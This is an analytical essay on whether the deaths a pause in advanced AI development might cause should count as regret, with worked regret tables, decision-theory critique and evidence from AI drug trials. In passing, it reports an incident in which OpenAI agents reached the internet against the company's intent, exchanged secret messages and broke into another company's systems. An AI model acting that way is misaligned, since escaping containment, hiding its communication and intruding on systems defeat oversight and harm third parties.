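# Counting forgone benefits of advanced AI as regret from pausing its development

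## The argument that delaying AI costs lives

Proposals to stop or slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are based on its dangers, the gravest of which is that it could kill everyone. People who want fast development respond that more capable AI would cure diseases, perhaps slow ageing, and make people much richer. They argue that during any delay people would die of things AI could have prevented, and that anyone who counts the deaths AI might cause should count these deaths too.

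Decision theorists define regret as the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen, calculated for each way the facts might turn out. If a government stops an AI that would have been safe, the regret consists of delayed cures and the patients who die without them, whereas if it allows an AI that turns out to be lethal, the regret is everyone's remaining years of life. How large the first regret is, and whether it can ever rival the second, depends on the argument that delay leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. Some people offer this argument as a caution, and at least one calls such delay murder.

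### Pauses and permanent halts

A pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to developing more capable AI. A permanent halt means never building more capable AI. A forgone benefit is a gain that comes late, or never, because of the pause.

Much of the argument's force depends on the words "or never", because people who die before a benefit arrives never receive it. A ten-year delay in a cure for heart failure may not harm a healthy 30-year-old, but for an 85-year-old whose heart is already failing, a ten-year pause has the same effect as a permanent halt.

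Pauses also differ in who imposes them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes three cases. A developer with a lead over its competitors could use that lead to take extra precautions, and such a pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. A government could impose a moratorium, which can last longer and can also continue after it has stopped being useful. Or many governments could agree on a prohibition and enforce it everywhere. Bostrom thinks this last kind is the most likely to become permanent, since it would leave no place where development could continue. A pause could become permanent without any bad faith if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. They would have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and after those decades their successors would have the same reasons. Bostrom expects competition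 to prevent this when there are several developers. He worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body.

The pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) gives a more commercial reason for the same fear in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Recent progress has depended on a huge and growing flow of investment, and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and research. The researcher Katja Grace (2026) finds the worry strange in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters think.

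No one has tested whether a pause in AI development would become permanent, so the probability is a matter of judgement, but it affects the expected loss from pausing. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is nine tenths of the loss from a temporary pause plus one tenth of the loss from a permanent halt, and the second part may well be larger.

### The choice in late 2026

Both a pause and a permanent halt are now before politicians. On September 3, 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, called for a pause after an incident at the AI company OpenAI. More than a thousand of its AI agents, which the company had meant to keep offline, had reached the internet, exchanged secret messages and broken into another company's computers. Maura Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that twenty days later Sanders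 unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry.

The heads of the leading companies have shifted their positions too, though not as far. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In the same essay, he wrote that failing to build the technology deprives humanity of its benefits, and mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but called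 it imperative to keep building smarter AI for now.

Neither company wants a pause. Amodei has called one "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026) quotes that passage and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want AI research paused as soon as possible to allow time for a deal with China. They think getting the risk very low will take many years of slower development.

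### Five premises

Stripped of rhetoric, the accelerationist argument (so called because its supporters want AI development to go faster, or at least not slower) runs like this:

1. People die every day of causes that advanced AI could remove.
2. A pause postpones the remedy.
3. Without the pause, advanced AI would have saved people who die in the meantime.
4. Their deaths are a cost of the pause.
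5. That cost can exceed the danger that the pause averts.

If all five hold, a pause can be worse than going ahead, even for someone who takes the danger seriously.

Premise 3 depends on the AI being safe, because an AI that killed everyone would not have saved the people who die during a pause. Someone who puts the chance of a safe outcome at one half should therefore expect half as many cures as they would if safety were certain. If they put the chance near zero, they should expect almost none, and the argument fails at this premise.

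A crude count of deaths shows the rough quantities involved in premise 5. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. About eight billion people are alive, so each percentage point off the probability of catastrophe (here, the death of everyone as a result of AI) saves 80 million of them in expectation. If safe AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a one-year pause would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. This figure is too crude to rely on, because no medicine reaches everyone at once, the chance that the AI fails reduces the expected loss from waiting, and the count treats a death at 9 and a death at 90 alike. But it shows why the argument is not silly, since a pause could fail to achieve even this small reduction.

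Matthew Barnett, a persistent defender of accelerating AI, weighs the deaths a delay would cause against the reduction in extinction risk. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because by his estimate nearly a billion people would die in that decade whom faster medical progress might have saved. His estimate looks high, since Bostrom's figure for daily deaths gives about 620 million over a decade. But the lower figure supports the same conclusion, because a one-point reduction in extinction risk is worth only 80 million lives, counting only people alive today.

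### From murder to surgery

The best-known and angriest version of the argument is in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the investment firm a16z, published in October 2023. Most of its more than 5,000 words defend technology and markets in general. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claims that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is still "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and went on to call deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder".

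Those two sentences claim much more than premise 4, which treats lost lives as a harm to be weighed against others. A hospital that buys one scanner and not another accepts that some lives may be lost, but it doesn't murder anyone. Murder is wrong even when it would bring about some good. If Andreessen is right to call the deaths murder, premise 5 hardly matters, because no one needs to compare them with the danger averted. He doesn't estimate that danger in the passage either. The reviewer at 404 Media complained that he was attacking a strawman, since most people who want rules for AI like technology well enough. On January 1, 2026, a16z re-posted the episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

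Barnett's version is less emotional and easier to test against evidence. He holds that a government that blocks medical progress by force harms the people who then die, and he sets aside far-future effects as too hard to predict. He grants that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. He thinks it is very low and doubts that delay would reduce it much, because past technologies became safer as people used them widely and fixed their faults, and hardly at all through waiting. Someone who agreed with him about the value of the cures but disagreed about the risk could support a pause.

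Bostrom's position is more surprising because it does not depend on the risk being low. He became known for arguing that humanity should put preventing its own extinction ahead of almost everything else. In the 2026 paper he considers only what would be best for people who already exist, and he concludes that they should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", though more slowly and one at a time.

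Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to risky heart surgery. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette made by critics of the AI race, because a roulette player can put the gun down and walk away unharmed, which makes it foolish to accept even a small chance of death for a thrill. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease has no such safe option. Without a bypass, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation could kill the patient, but if it goes well, it adds many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Waiting for that surgeon corresponds to pausing AI development, during which researchers might learn to make AI safer.

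The comparison is right that the baseline is not safe, but it suggests an urgency that applies only to some people. Bostrom's patient has months left. He estimates that the average person now alive has about forty years, and a patient with that long to live would usually let the surgeons practise a little longer. The comparison fits the very old and the gravely ill well, and Bostrom notes that they should prefer earlier launch dates than the young and healthy. Unlike the patient, whoever launches a superintelligence also chooses for everybody else.

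Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects instead to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology. The surgery analogy allows for this because hospitals can improve, but the roulette analogy does not.

Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best course is to move quickly until AI of roughly human-level generality exists, then pause briefly before deploying it fully, while researchers can study the real system. He also says that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. No one controls when superintelligence arrives, and a clumsy attempt at a pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes, or come too early and discredit a later pause that was needed.

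### The case against

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument because they regard catastrophe as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. They want a global ban on advanced AI, on research into better algorithms and on the computing infrastructure behind it. Soares discussed some of their reasons with Jim Rutt in *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*: developers grow these systems and cannot read their inner workings, and good goals are a narrow target. If that is right, premise 3 is false for practical purposes, because the patients who die during a ban would have died anyway, along with everyone else. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In the terms above, they want a pause, but one so long that most people now alive could not tell it from a permanent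 halt.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that benefits must be weighed against risks, and that a superintelligence with the right goals would probably extend lives enormously. He nonetheless calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom reaches his conclusion by considering only people alive today, and almost only their own well-being, although many of them care about later generations. He suspects that the average person, offered a thousand years of life at a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse, would think the question mad. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström thus disputes the last two premises, and his objections could stand even if every cure arrived on schedule.

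The premises require different kinds of evidence. The first two depend on which benefits need more capable AI, since a pause does not forgo a cure that today's systems or ordinary medicine would have found anyway. The second and fifth change if a rival keeps building, because the cures and the catastrophe may then arrive despite the pause. The fourth is a moral claim that depends on whether failing to save a life counts the same as taking one. The fifth raises the most questions: whether people who do not yet exist count, whether a limited gain can make up for the loss of everything, and how long a delay is justified for someone who values later years less. Nobody can quantify any of this until the cures and the catastrophe are measured in the same unit, most obviously years of life.

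## How a regret table records a missed gain

A regret table is calculated from a table of payoffs, which has a row for each option and a column for each state of the world. A state of the world is a possible set of facts that the chooser does not control. In the example below, the options are to build advanced AI now, to pause for ten years and then build it, and never to build it. The states are that the AI is safe already, that it becomes safe only after ten more years of research, and that it is never safe. The chooser does not know which is true.

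### Payoffs in years of life

Bostrom gives the figures for the table. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result. He supposes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent. At that constant risk, a person could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If a launch goes wrong, everyone dies and the payoff is 0.

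The pause needs a short calculation. Bostrom treats the mortality hazard, the yearly chance of dying, as constant. Before advanced AI the hazard is m0 = 1/40, which is the constant hazard that gives a remaining life of 40 years (real people's risk rises with age). After a successful launch it is m1 = 1/1400. The share of people who survive a pause of t years is e^(−m0·t), and if the launch then succeeds, expected life-years per person are

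(1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) / m1

The first term is the years people live during the pause, and the second is the long life survivors have afterward. When t = 10, 77.9 percent of people survive the pause, and the terms are 8.8 and 1,090.3, which add up to about 1,099. If the launch fails, only the first term remains, which rounds to 9.

| Payoff (life-years per person) | Safe now | Safe after ten years' work | Never safe |
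|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-year pause, then build | 1,099 | 1,099 | 9 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The pause row assumes that the developers go ahead after ten years whatever they have learned, even if the AI can never be safe. It also assumes that nobody else builds the AI in the meantime, though a rival might.

### From payoffs to regrets

Write v(a, s) for the payoff of option a in state s. The regret of a in s is

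R(a, s) = max v(b, s) − v(a, s)

where the maximum is over every option b on the menu, including a itself. Regret is therefore never negative, and in each state at least one option has a regret of zero. Someone who follows minimax regret finds the largest regret in each row and chooses the row where that number is smallest.

The best payoff is 1,400 if the AI is safe now, 1,099 if it needs ten years' work and 40 if it can never be safe. Each regret is the best payoff in the column minus the option's own payoff.

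| Regret (life-years per person) | Safe now | Safe after ten years' work | Never safe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 1,099 | 40 | 1,099 |
| Ten-year pause, then build | 301 | 0 | 31 | 301 |
| Never build | 1,360 | 1,059 | 0 | 1,360 |

The pause wins, but never building would win under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst payoff is least bad. Never building has a worst payoff of 40, while the other two options have worst payoffs of 0 and 9.

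The 301 is the forgone benefit of a pause that turns out to have been unnecessary. It equals the 22.1 percent of people who die during the ten years, multiplied by the 1,360 years that a successful launch would have added to each of their lives. Never building has a regret of 1,360 in the same column because everyone misses the gain. In this model, people who die during the pause lose as much as they would under a permanent halt, and the survivors lose nothing.

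Building now kills everyone in two of the three states, but its regret is 1,099 in one and only 40 in the other, because regret depends on how long the victims could have lived under the best available option. An unnecessary pause therefore has more than seven times the regret of killing everyone in a world where AI could never have been made safe. Many people will find that absurd. It follows from counting only the years of people now alive and from treating a person's thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first, and either assumption can be disputed.

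If the never-safe column is removed, the pause still wins, with a largest regret of 301. If the column for ten years' work is removed instead, building now wins, with a largest regret of 40. The case for the pause therefore depends on the possibility that ten years of research would make a lethal AI safe, which Barnett doubts. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) warn that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. In earlier work on electricity planning, *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) proved that two extreme scenarios determine the answer when the decision is how much of one thing to provide and costs are convex (each further step away from the best amount costs at least as much as the last).

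### Regret, the feeling and opportunity cost

The rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's paper *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), which adapts Abraham Wald's rule of minimising the greatest possible loss. In Wald's typical problems, the best option in each state has zero loss, so loss and regret are equal. Savage (1972), in the revised edition of his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, recalls that he thought the regret version was Wald's own idea until Wald told him otherwise.

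Savage called the quantity "loss" rather than "regret" because he found "regret" "charged with emotion" and because it suggests that the chooser eventually learns what they missed. Both points matter for advanced AI. If it kills everyone, nobody will be left to feel regret. If nobody ever builds it, nobody will find out whether it would have been safe, but the table still records a regret of 1,360 for the case in which it would have been.

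A separate body of work studies the feeling of regret. In the early 1980s, several economists proposed that people will give up some expected return to avoid discovering later that they could have done better. Savage's paper on minimax regret, which Anderson and Zachary credit, came thirty years before those writings, though Zachary's 2016 paper dates minimax regret to them.

Regret also differs from opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. Opportunity cost can be defined without states of the world. For example, the opportunity cost of an evening at the cinema is the value of whatever else one would have done with the evening. Opportunity cost can also be large when the choice was right. If AI is safe now, building it now has an opportunity cost of 1,099, the value of pausing, but a regret of 0.

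In a regret table, a pause misses a gain only if the AI is already safe. If the AI needs ten years' work to be safe, the pause is the best option, and the people who die during it would have done no better under any alternative. The slogan that a pause costs lives describes the missed gain as an opportunity cost without specifying the state.

British electricity planners call minimax regret "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary describe how National Grid uses it each year to decide which network reinforcements to start. They think it appeals to public bodies because it follows a clear procedure and needs no probabilities, which gives firms that lose out less reason to suspect favouritism. Minimax regret also leaves out costs that the decision does not affect. For example, a country that switches to hydrogen heating will pay for hydrogen infrastructure however many power stations it builds.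 If planners minimised the greatest total cost instead, that expense could determine how many power stations they chose to build.

### Maximin and the missed gain

Someone who follows maximin compares only the worst payoff in each row, and the 1,400 is not one of them, so they would still choose never to build if that payoff were 14 million.

If the gain from success is small, minimax regret can favour never building. Bostrom also considers a disappointing success, after which people can expect to live 60 more years instead of 40. A pause followed by a successful launch would give them 56 years. The largest regrets are 56 for building now, 31 for pausing and 20 for never building, so never building is the best choice under minimax regret, as it is under maximin. Minimax regret favours pausing only if success would give people more than about 71 years.

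Savage argued against Wald's version, which amounts to maximin, with the example of a man who is about to climb his ladder when he realises that it may be defective. Replacing it costs him 1 unit whether or not it is sound. Using it gains him 1 if it is sound and loses him 10 if it is not. Under maximin he replaces it, which may be sensible, but he would do so however strongly tests suggested that it was sound.

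Suppose a free test catches 95 percent of defective ladders and never flags a sound one. An owner who trusts the test loses 1.45 on average if the ladder is defective. Maximin rules out trusting the test, because buying a new ladder never loses more than 1. But trusting the test has a regret of at most 0.45, while buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one was sound.

The same thing happens with AI. Suppose the developers test their system at the end of the pause and abandon it if it fails. If the test is perfect, the pause yields 40 when AI can never be safe. It then ties with never building under maximin and does far better in the other two columns. If the test misses one lethal system in twenty, the pause yields 38.4 in the never-safe column, and never building is again best under maximin. The pause's largest regret is 301 in both cases, provided the test never fails a safe system.

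Puppe and Schlag (2006) examine the complaint that maximin focuses on the worst state however bad it is. They find that if payoffs in some states are always lower than in all others, a chooser can ignore those bad states and still satisfy the usual axioms for maximin. This result does not let maximin count the missed gain here, because payoffs in the never-safe column are not always lower than in the others. Building now yields 0 both in that column and in the column for ten years' work.

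Maximin has defenders, but they restrict it to special circumstances. John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, thought it unsuitable for most choices under uncertainty. He set out three conditions that make it reasonable: the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, the other options have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept, and the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum maximin guarantees. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, used these conditions to say when precaution is justified, with climate change as a leading case. He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that people could not invoke the principle against every imaginable disaster.

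For AI, the hardest condition of Gardiner's principle to meet is that people care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum. That minimum is 40 life-years, and the possible gain above it is 1,360. Someone could still care little for the gain if they held what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. An average person in their early thirties, with 40 years left, would reach about that age without AI. Bostrom rejects the view. He suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the hypothetical medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is evidence that old people value more life, but not much evidence about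 whether anyone wants another thousand years. Accelerationists do care about the gain, so an argument from Gardiner's principle will not persuade them.

Cass Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) considers the rule as a guide for regulators. He accepts that it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is terrible. But he objects that eliminating the worst case may also eliminate extraordinary gains, and AI is a clear example. Never building it removes both the 0-year and the 1,400-year outcomes from the table. The objection is strong against a permanent halt but much weaker against a pause, which keeps 1,099 of the 1,400 years if the AI was safe all along.

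### Taking the pause off the menu

Amodei calls a pause infeasible. If he is right, the pause row should not be in the table, and the regrets have to be recalculated.

| Regret without the pause | Safe now | Safe after ten years' work | Never safe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Never build | 1,360 | 0 | 0 | 1,360 |

With no pause available, building now has the lowest maximum regret, at 40. If the AI needs ten years' work, building now still kills everyone, but its regret falls from 1,099 to 40 because the best available outcome in that state is now 40 years of ordinary life.

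People who agree on every payoff can therefore still reach different conclusions if they disagree about whether a pause is possible or how likely it is to become permanent. If the chance of a permanent pause is one in ten in every state, the largest regret from pausing rises from 301 to 407, and pausing still ranks first. Building now ranks above it once the chance reaches about 38 percent.

An option's regret depends on what else is available, which decision theorists call menu dependence. Removing the pause does not reverse any ranking, since building now already had a smaller maximum regret than never building (1,099 against 1,360) and moves up to first place. The standard objection to minimax regret concerns a worse problem, which is that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the order of two others.

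Suppose the menu has no pause but includes an untried AI design that would be ready in three and a half months. This design is safe only if the ordinary design needs ten years' work, and otherwise it kills everyone, so its payoffs are about 0, 1,390 and 0. Nobody following the rule would choose it, because its regret is 1,400 if the ordinary design is safe now. But adding it raises the maximum regret of building now to 1,390, so never building, still at 1,360, becomes the choice under the rule.

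The example is contrived, but Anderson and Zachary prove that the problem is general. If an option is strictly better than the others in at least one state, adding another option with suitable payoffs can make the rule choose it. They worry that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this. They also give an example of a cycle, in which the rule chooses y over x, z over y, and x over z when only two options are available at a time. Zachary calls it somewhat illogical that the preference between two decisions should depend on a third. Savage reports the same objection from the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a customer who, on hearing that the butcher has geese, asks for duck instead of chicken.

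Mathematicians and economists have tried to determine how much menu dependence minimax regret involves. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for choosing under uncertainty by the axioms they satisfy. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought later work of this kind into one framework. According to Anderson and Zachary's summary, minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies all eight of his axioms. One of these axioms limits menu dependence. If a new option is no better in any state than the best existing option in that state, adding it cannot change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen.

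Adding a five-year pause to the table doesn't change the existing regrets if five years is too short to make a dangerous AI safe. The pause then has a payoff of 1,240 when the AI is safe now and about 5 in the other two states. One existing option does better in all three states, so the best payoff in each state stays the same. A new option can change the existing regrets only if it would have been the best choice in some state.

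Savage agrees that it would be absurd to say that minimax regret identifies the best option, but he knows of nobody who says so. He treats it as a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot work out what is best. He adds that a rule without menu dependence has to rank all options consistently, and that a ranking which also meets his other requirements amounts to having probabilities. Anderson and Zachary similarly prove that, with at least three options, any rule that is based continuously on regrets and avoids menu dependence is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Maximin avoids both menu dependence and probabilities because it ignores the missed gain.

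A further defence, which suits forgone benefits particularly well, is that what people miss depends on what they could have had. If a pause is available and would have made the AI safe, building now forgoes 1,099 years per person. If no pause is available, those years were never available either. This justifies the change in regret when the pause disappears, but it does not fully answer Chernoff. In the example with the untried design, building now falls short of the new opportunity by 1,390 years, and never building falls short by 1,350. The gap between them in that column is still 40 years, and it is hard to see why an opportunity that both options miss should reverse their order.

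Savage also reads the table as a way for a group to compromise, with each column representing one person's opinion instead of a possible fact. Suppose three people must decide together. One is certain that AI is safe now, another that it needs ten years' work, and the third that it can never be safe. By their own estimates, a pause falls short of the best option by 301, 0 and 31 life-years respectively. Either of the other options would fall short by more than a thousand for at least one of them.

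Menu dependence is less odd on this reading, because compromises do shift when new proposals arrive. Savage imagines a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is also available, and settles on duck. But he calls the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or nearly all of them do. One person who is sure that AI is safe now would count as much as everyone else combined.

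### One unit and no probabilities of states

Regret is the difference between two payoffs, so all payoffs have to be in the same unit, and equal differences in that unit have to mean equal differences in value. Maximin only requires ranking the payoffs, for example knowing that 40 years of life is better than 9 and that 9 is better than none. Minimax regret also requires accepting that going from 1,099 to 1,400 years is worth as much as going from 0 to 301. Someone who thinks the first 301 years matter more has to convert the payoffs into a measure of value before subtracting, and may reach a different verdict. If the missed gain is in dollars and the catastrophe is in deaths, comparing them also requires deciding how many dollars a death is worth.

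The table assigns no probabilities to the states, though its life-years are averages that depend on the yearly chance of dying. Leaving out these probabilities is useful when people disagree as widely as they do about the danger of AI, but it means that minimax regret ignores whatever they do know. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that AI is safe now and gives each of the other two states a 5 percent chance. On average, building now gives 1,260 life-years and pausing gives 1,045, but minimax regret still favours the pause.

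Savage gave a similar example in the 1950s, an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. He thought betting against this was plainly sound, but under his version of minimax regret, which allows people to choose by lottery, the right course was to toss a coin. Allowing lotteries in the AI example lowers the largest expected regret from 301 to 236. The best policy is then to build now with a probability of about 21 percent and otherwise pause, which a government would probably find hard to explain to its citizens.

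Savage thought the rule acceptable mainly when the smallest achievable maximum regret is small compared with what is at stake under other serious options, and when the states that determine the result are not close to incredible. The pause does only moderately well on the first test. Its maximum regret of 301 life-years is about a quarter of the 1,099 that building now risks, but more than seven times what the average person has left. By 1971, when he wrote the preface to the revised edition, Savage had lost confidence in the rule. He listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and thought people should use their own probabilities, however rough.

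Anyone who assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes does not need a regret table. Anderson and Zachary point out that minimising expected regret always leads to the same choice as minimising expected cost, because the best payoff in each column is the same whatever one chooses. One can therefore work directly with the payoffs and calculate the break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building have equal expected value.

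## Which benefits a pause really forgoes

In the base table, an unnecessary ten-year pause has a regret of 301 life-years per person. That figure is based on the unrealistic assumptions that AI would cut death rates on the day of its launch and that medicine would make no progress during a pause. A pause forgoes a benefit only if the benefit would have come without the pause and does not come in time with it.

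Whether a delayed benefit arrives in time depends on when each person needs it. Suppose more capable AI would have led to a cure for pancreatic cancer in 2032, and a ten-year pause delays the cure until 2042. A patient who dies of the disease in 2030 loses nothing to the pause, because even the earlier cure would have come too late. Someone who develops the cancer in 2045 also loses nothing, because the cure is available by then. But a patient who dies of it in 2036 loses the rest of their life. If researchers using existing AI find the same cure in 2034, only the patients who die between 2032 and 2034 die because of the pause.

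The toll of a pause is therefore the number of people who die of a curable condition between the date when the cure would have come and the date when it does come. This is different from the number who die while the pause lasts. People who die of the condition between those two dates never get the cure. For those still alive on the second date, it is only delayed, though some of them will have been ill while they waited.

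### What carries on during a pause

Models that have already been released stay in use during a pause, so chemists can still use them to propose molecules and doctors can still use them to read scans. People take years to find the best uses of a new tool, so the benefits of existing models would probably keep growing for some time. The later a pause begins, the better these models are and the less the pause forgoes. A government could also exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Medical research that doesn't use AI would continue as before.

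Barnett doubts that specialised tools could make up for much of the loss. He expects AlphaFold to do far less for human health than general-purpose agents that can take over many kinds of jobs, because medical treatments depend on the whole economy. He points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, since the scanners depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He adds that people fear such agents for the same ability that would make them useful, that of doing almost any job, which would mean that removing the danger also removes the benefit.

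This is a good argument against expecting AlphaFold and its successors to cure ageing on their own. But it also implies that cures would take a while even with general agents, because people or machines would still have to build the modern counterpart of the helium plants.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. AJMC (2026) reported that the pill completely cleared the skin of about a quarter to a third of patients in the final trials, a result that used to require injections. It is doubtful whether AI deserves the credit, because the company that discovered the drug combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its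 head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Zasocitinib would also add very little to a table of life-years, because psoriasis seldom kills.

Rentosertib is a better test. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is usually fatal, and its developers used generative AI to find both the protein it targets and the molecule itself. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The first patient in the large confirmatory trial took the drug in September 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. A pause that began tomorrow would not move that date or forgo the drug, which already exists. It would forgo whatever more capable AI would have added, which nobody can test in a trial.

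Clinical trial results so far give some idea of how much AI improves a drug's odds. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) examined companies built around AI and found that 80 to 90 percent of their molecules passed Phase 1, the first safety trials in people. ProMarket, describing a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen such molecules, puts the historical norm at about half. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, only about 40 percent of the AI-discovered molecules passed. ProMarket calls that ordinary, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives an industry average of 29 percent. The disagreement hardly matters, because PitchBook, the data firm behind BioSpace's comparison, counted just ten completed trials. Even if all ten were in Phase 2, the difference between 29 and 40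 percent is about one drug.

Assuming that AI-discovered drugs do no better than others in the final phase, the consultants concluded that the net effect was positive but modest. Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the Phase 1 advantage may not last. One closely watched candidate, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, never got past an early trial.

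A higher pass rate gives patients more drugs, but it doesn't make any of them arrive sooner. Bilodeau says developing a drug usually takes up to 15 years. Chemists identified zasocitinib in 2020, so approval in early 2027 would come about seven years later. AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but the rentosertib trial treats each patient for a year, and even more capable AI couldn't shorten that. A drug against ageing could take even longer to test. Unless regulators accept an early sign, such as a change in the blood, researchers must wait for enough participants to die before they can show that the drug extends life.

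### Forecasts of faster medical progress

Amodei expects much more than better pass rates. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Bostrom cites on the medical promise of AI, forecasts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He also argues that trials could get faster, since they are slow largely because so many drugs barely work, and a drug with a large effect takes less time to test.

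The drugs now in late trials aren't evidence for or against his claim, because they come from far weaker systems than the ones he has in mind. If he is right, medicine would make about a century of progress in a decade without a pause. During a ten-year pause, it would make ten years of ordinary progress plus whatever researchers got out of existing models. The difference is large, but most of it would come later, once development resumed.

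Bostrom takes superintelligence seriously, but he doubts that systems just short of it would cut death rates quickly. He writes that new treatments must go through long trials and then need more time to reach enough people to make a difference worldwide. He makes this point about the period before a launch, but the same delays apply after one, and his basic model leaves them out. A superintelligence might speed up trials and build factories faster than people can, but both would still take time.

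### How many people die waiting

Bostrom counts about 62 million deaths a year, which is 0.75 percent of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. But the table uses his mortality hazard of 1/40, which means that 2.5 percent of people die each year. That would be more than 200 million deaths, over three times the true number.

The two figures differ because the model assumes a constant hazard, which makes a child as likely to die next year as an elderly person. In reality, people mostly die late in life. Half the world's people are younger than about 31, and few of them will die in the next ten years, although nearly all will die within eighty.

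With a constant hazard of 0.75 percent a year, the regret of an unnecessary ten-year pause falls from 301 life-years to about 92. That is too low, because the same hazard would give the average person another 133 years of life without any help from AI. The population's death rate stays low partly because babies keep joining it, but the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The true regret therefore lies between 92 and 301 life-years.

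A simple way to combine them is to start the death rate at 0.75 percent and let it grow by about 3.8 percent a year, which again gives an average remaining life of 40 years.

| Yearly death rate of people now alive | Share who die in ten years | Regret of the pause if AI is safe now (life-years per person) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent throughout | 22.1 percent | 301 |
| 0.75 percent throughout | 7.2 percent | 92 |
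| 0.75 percent at first, rising 3.8 percent a year | 8.7 percent | 112 |

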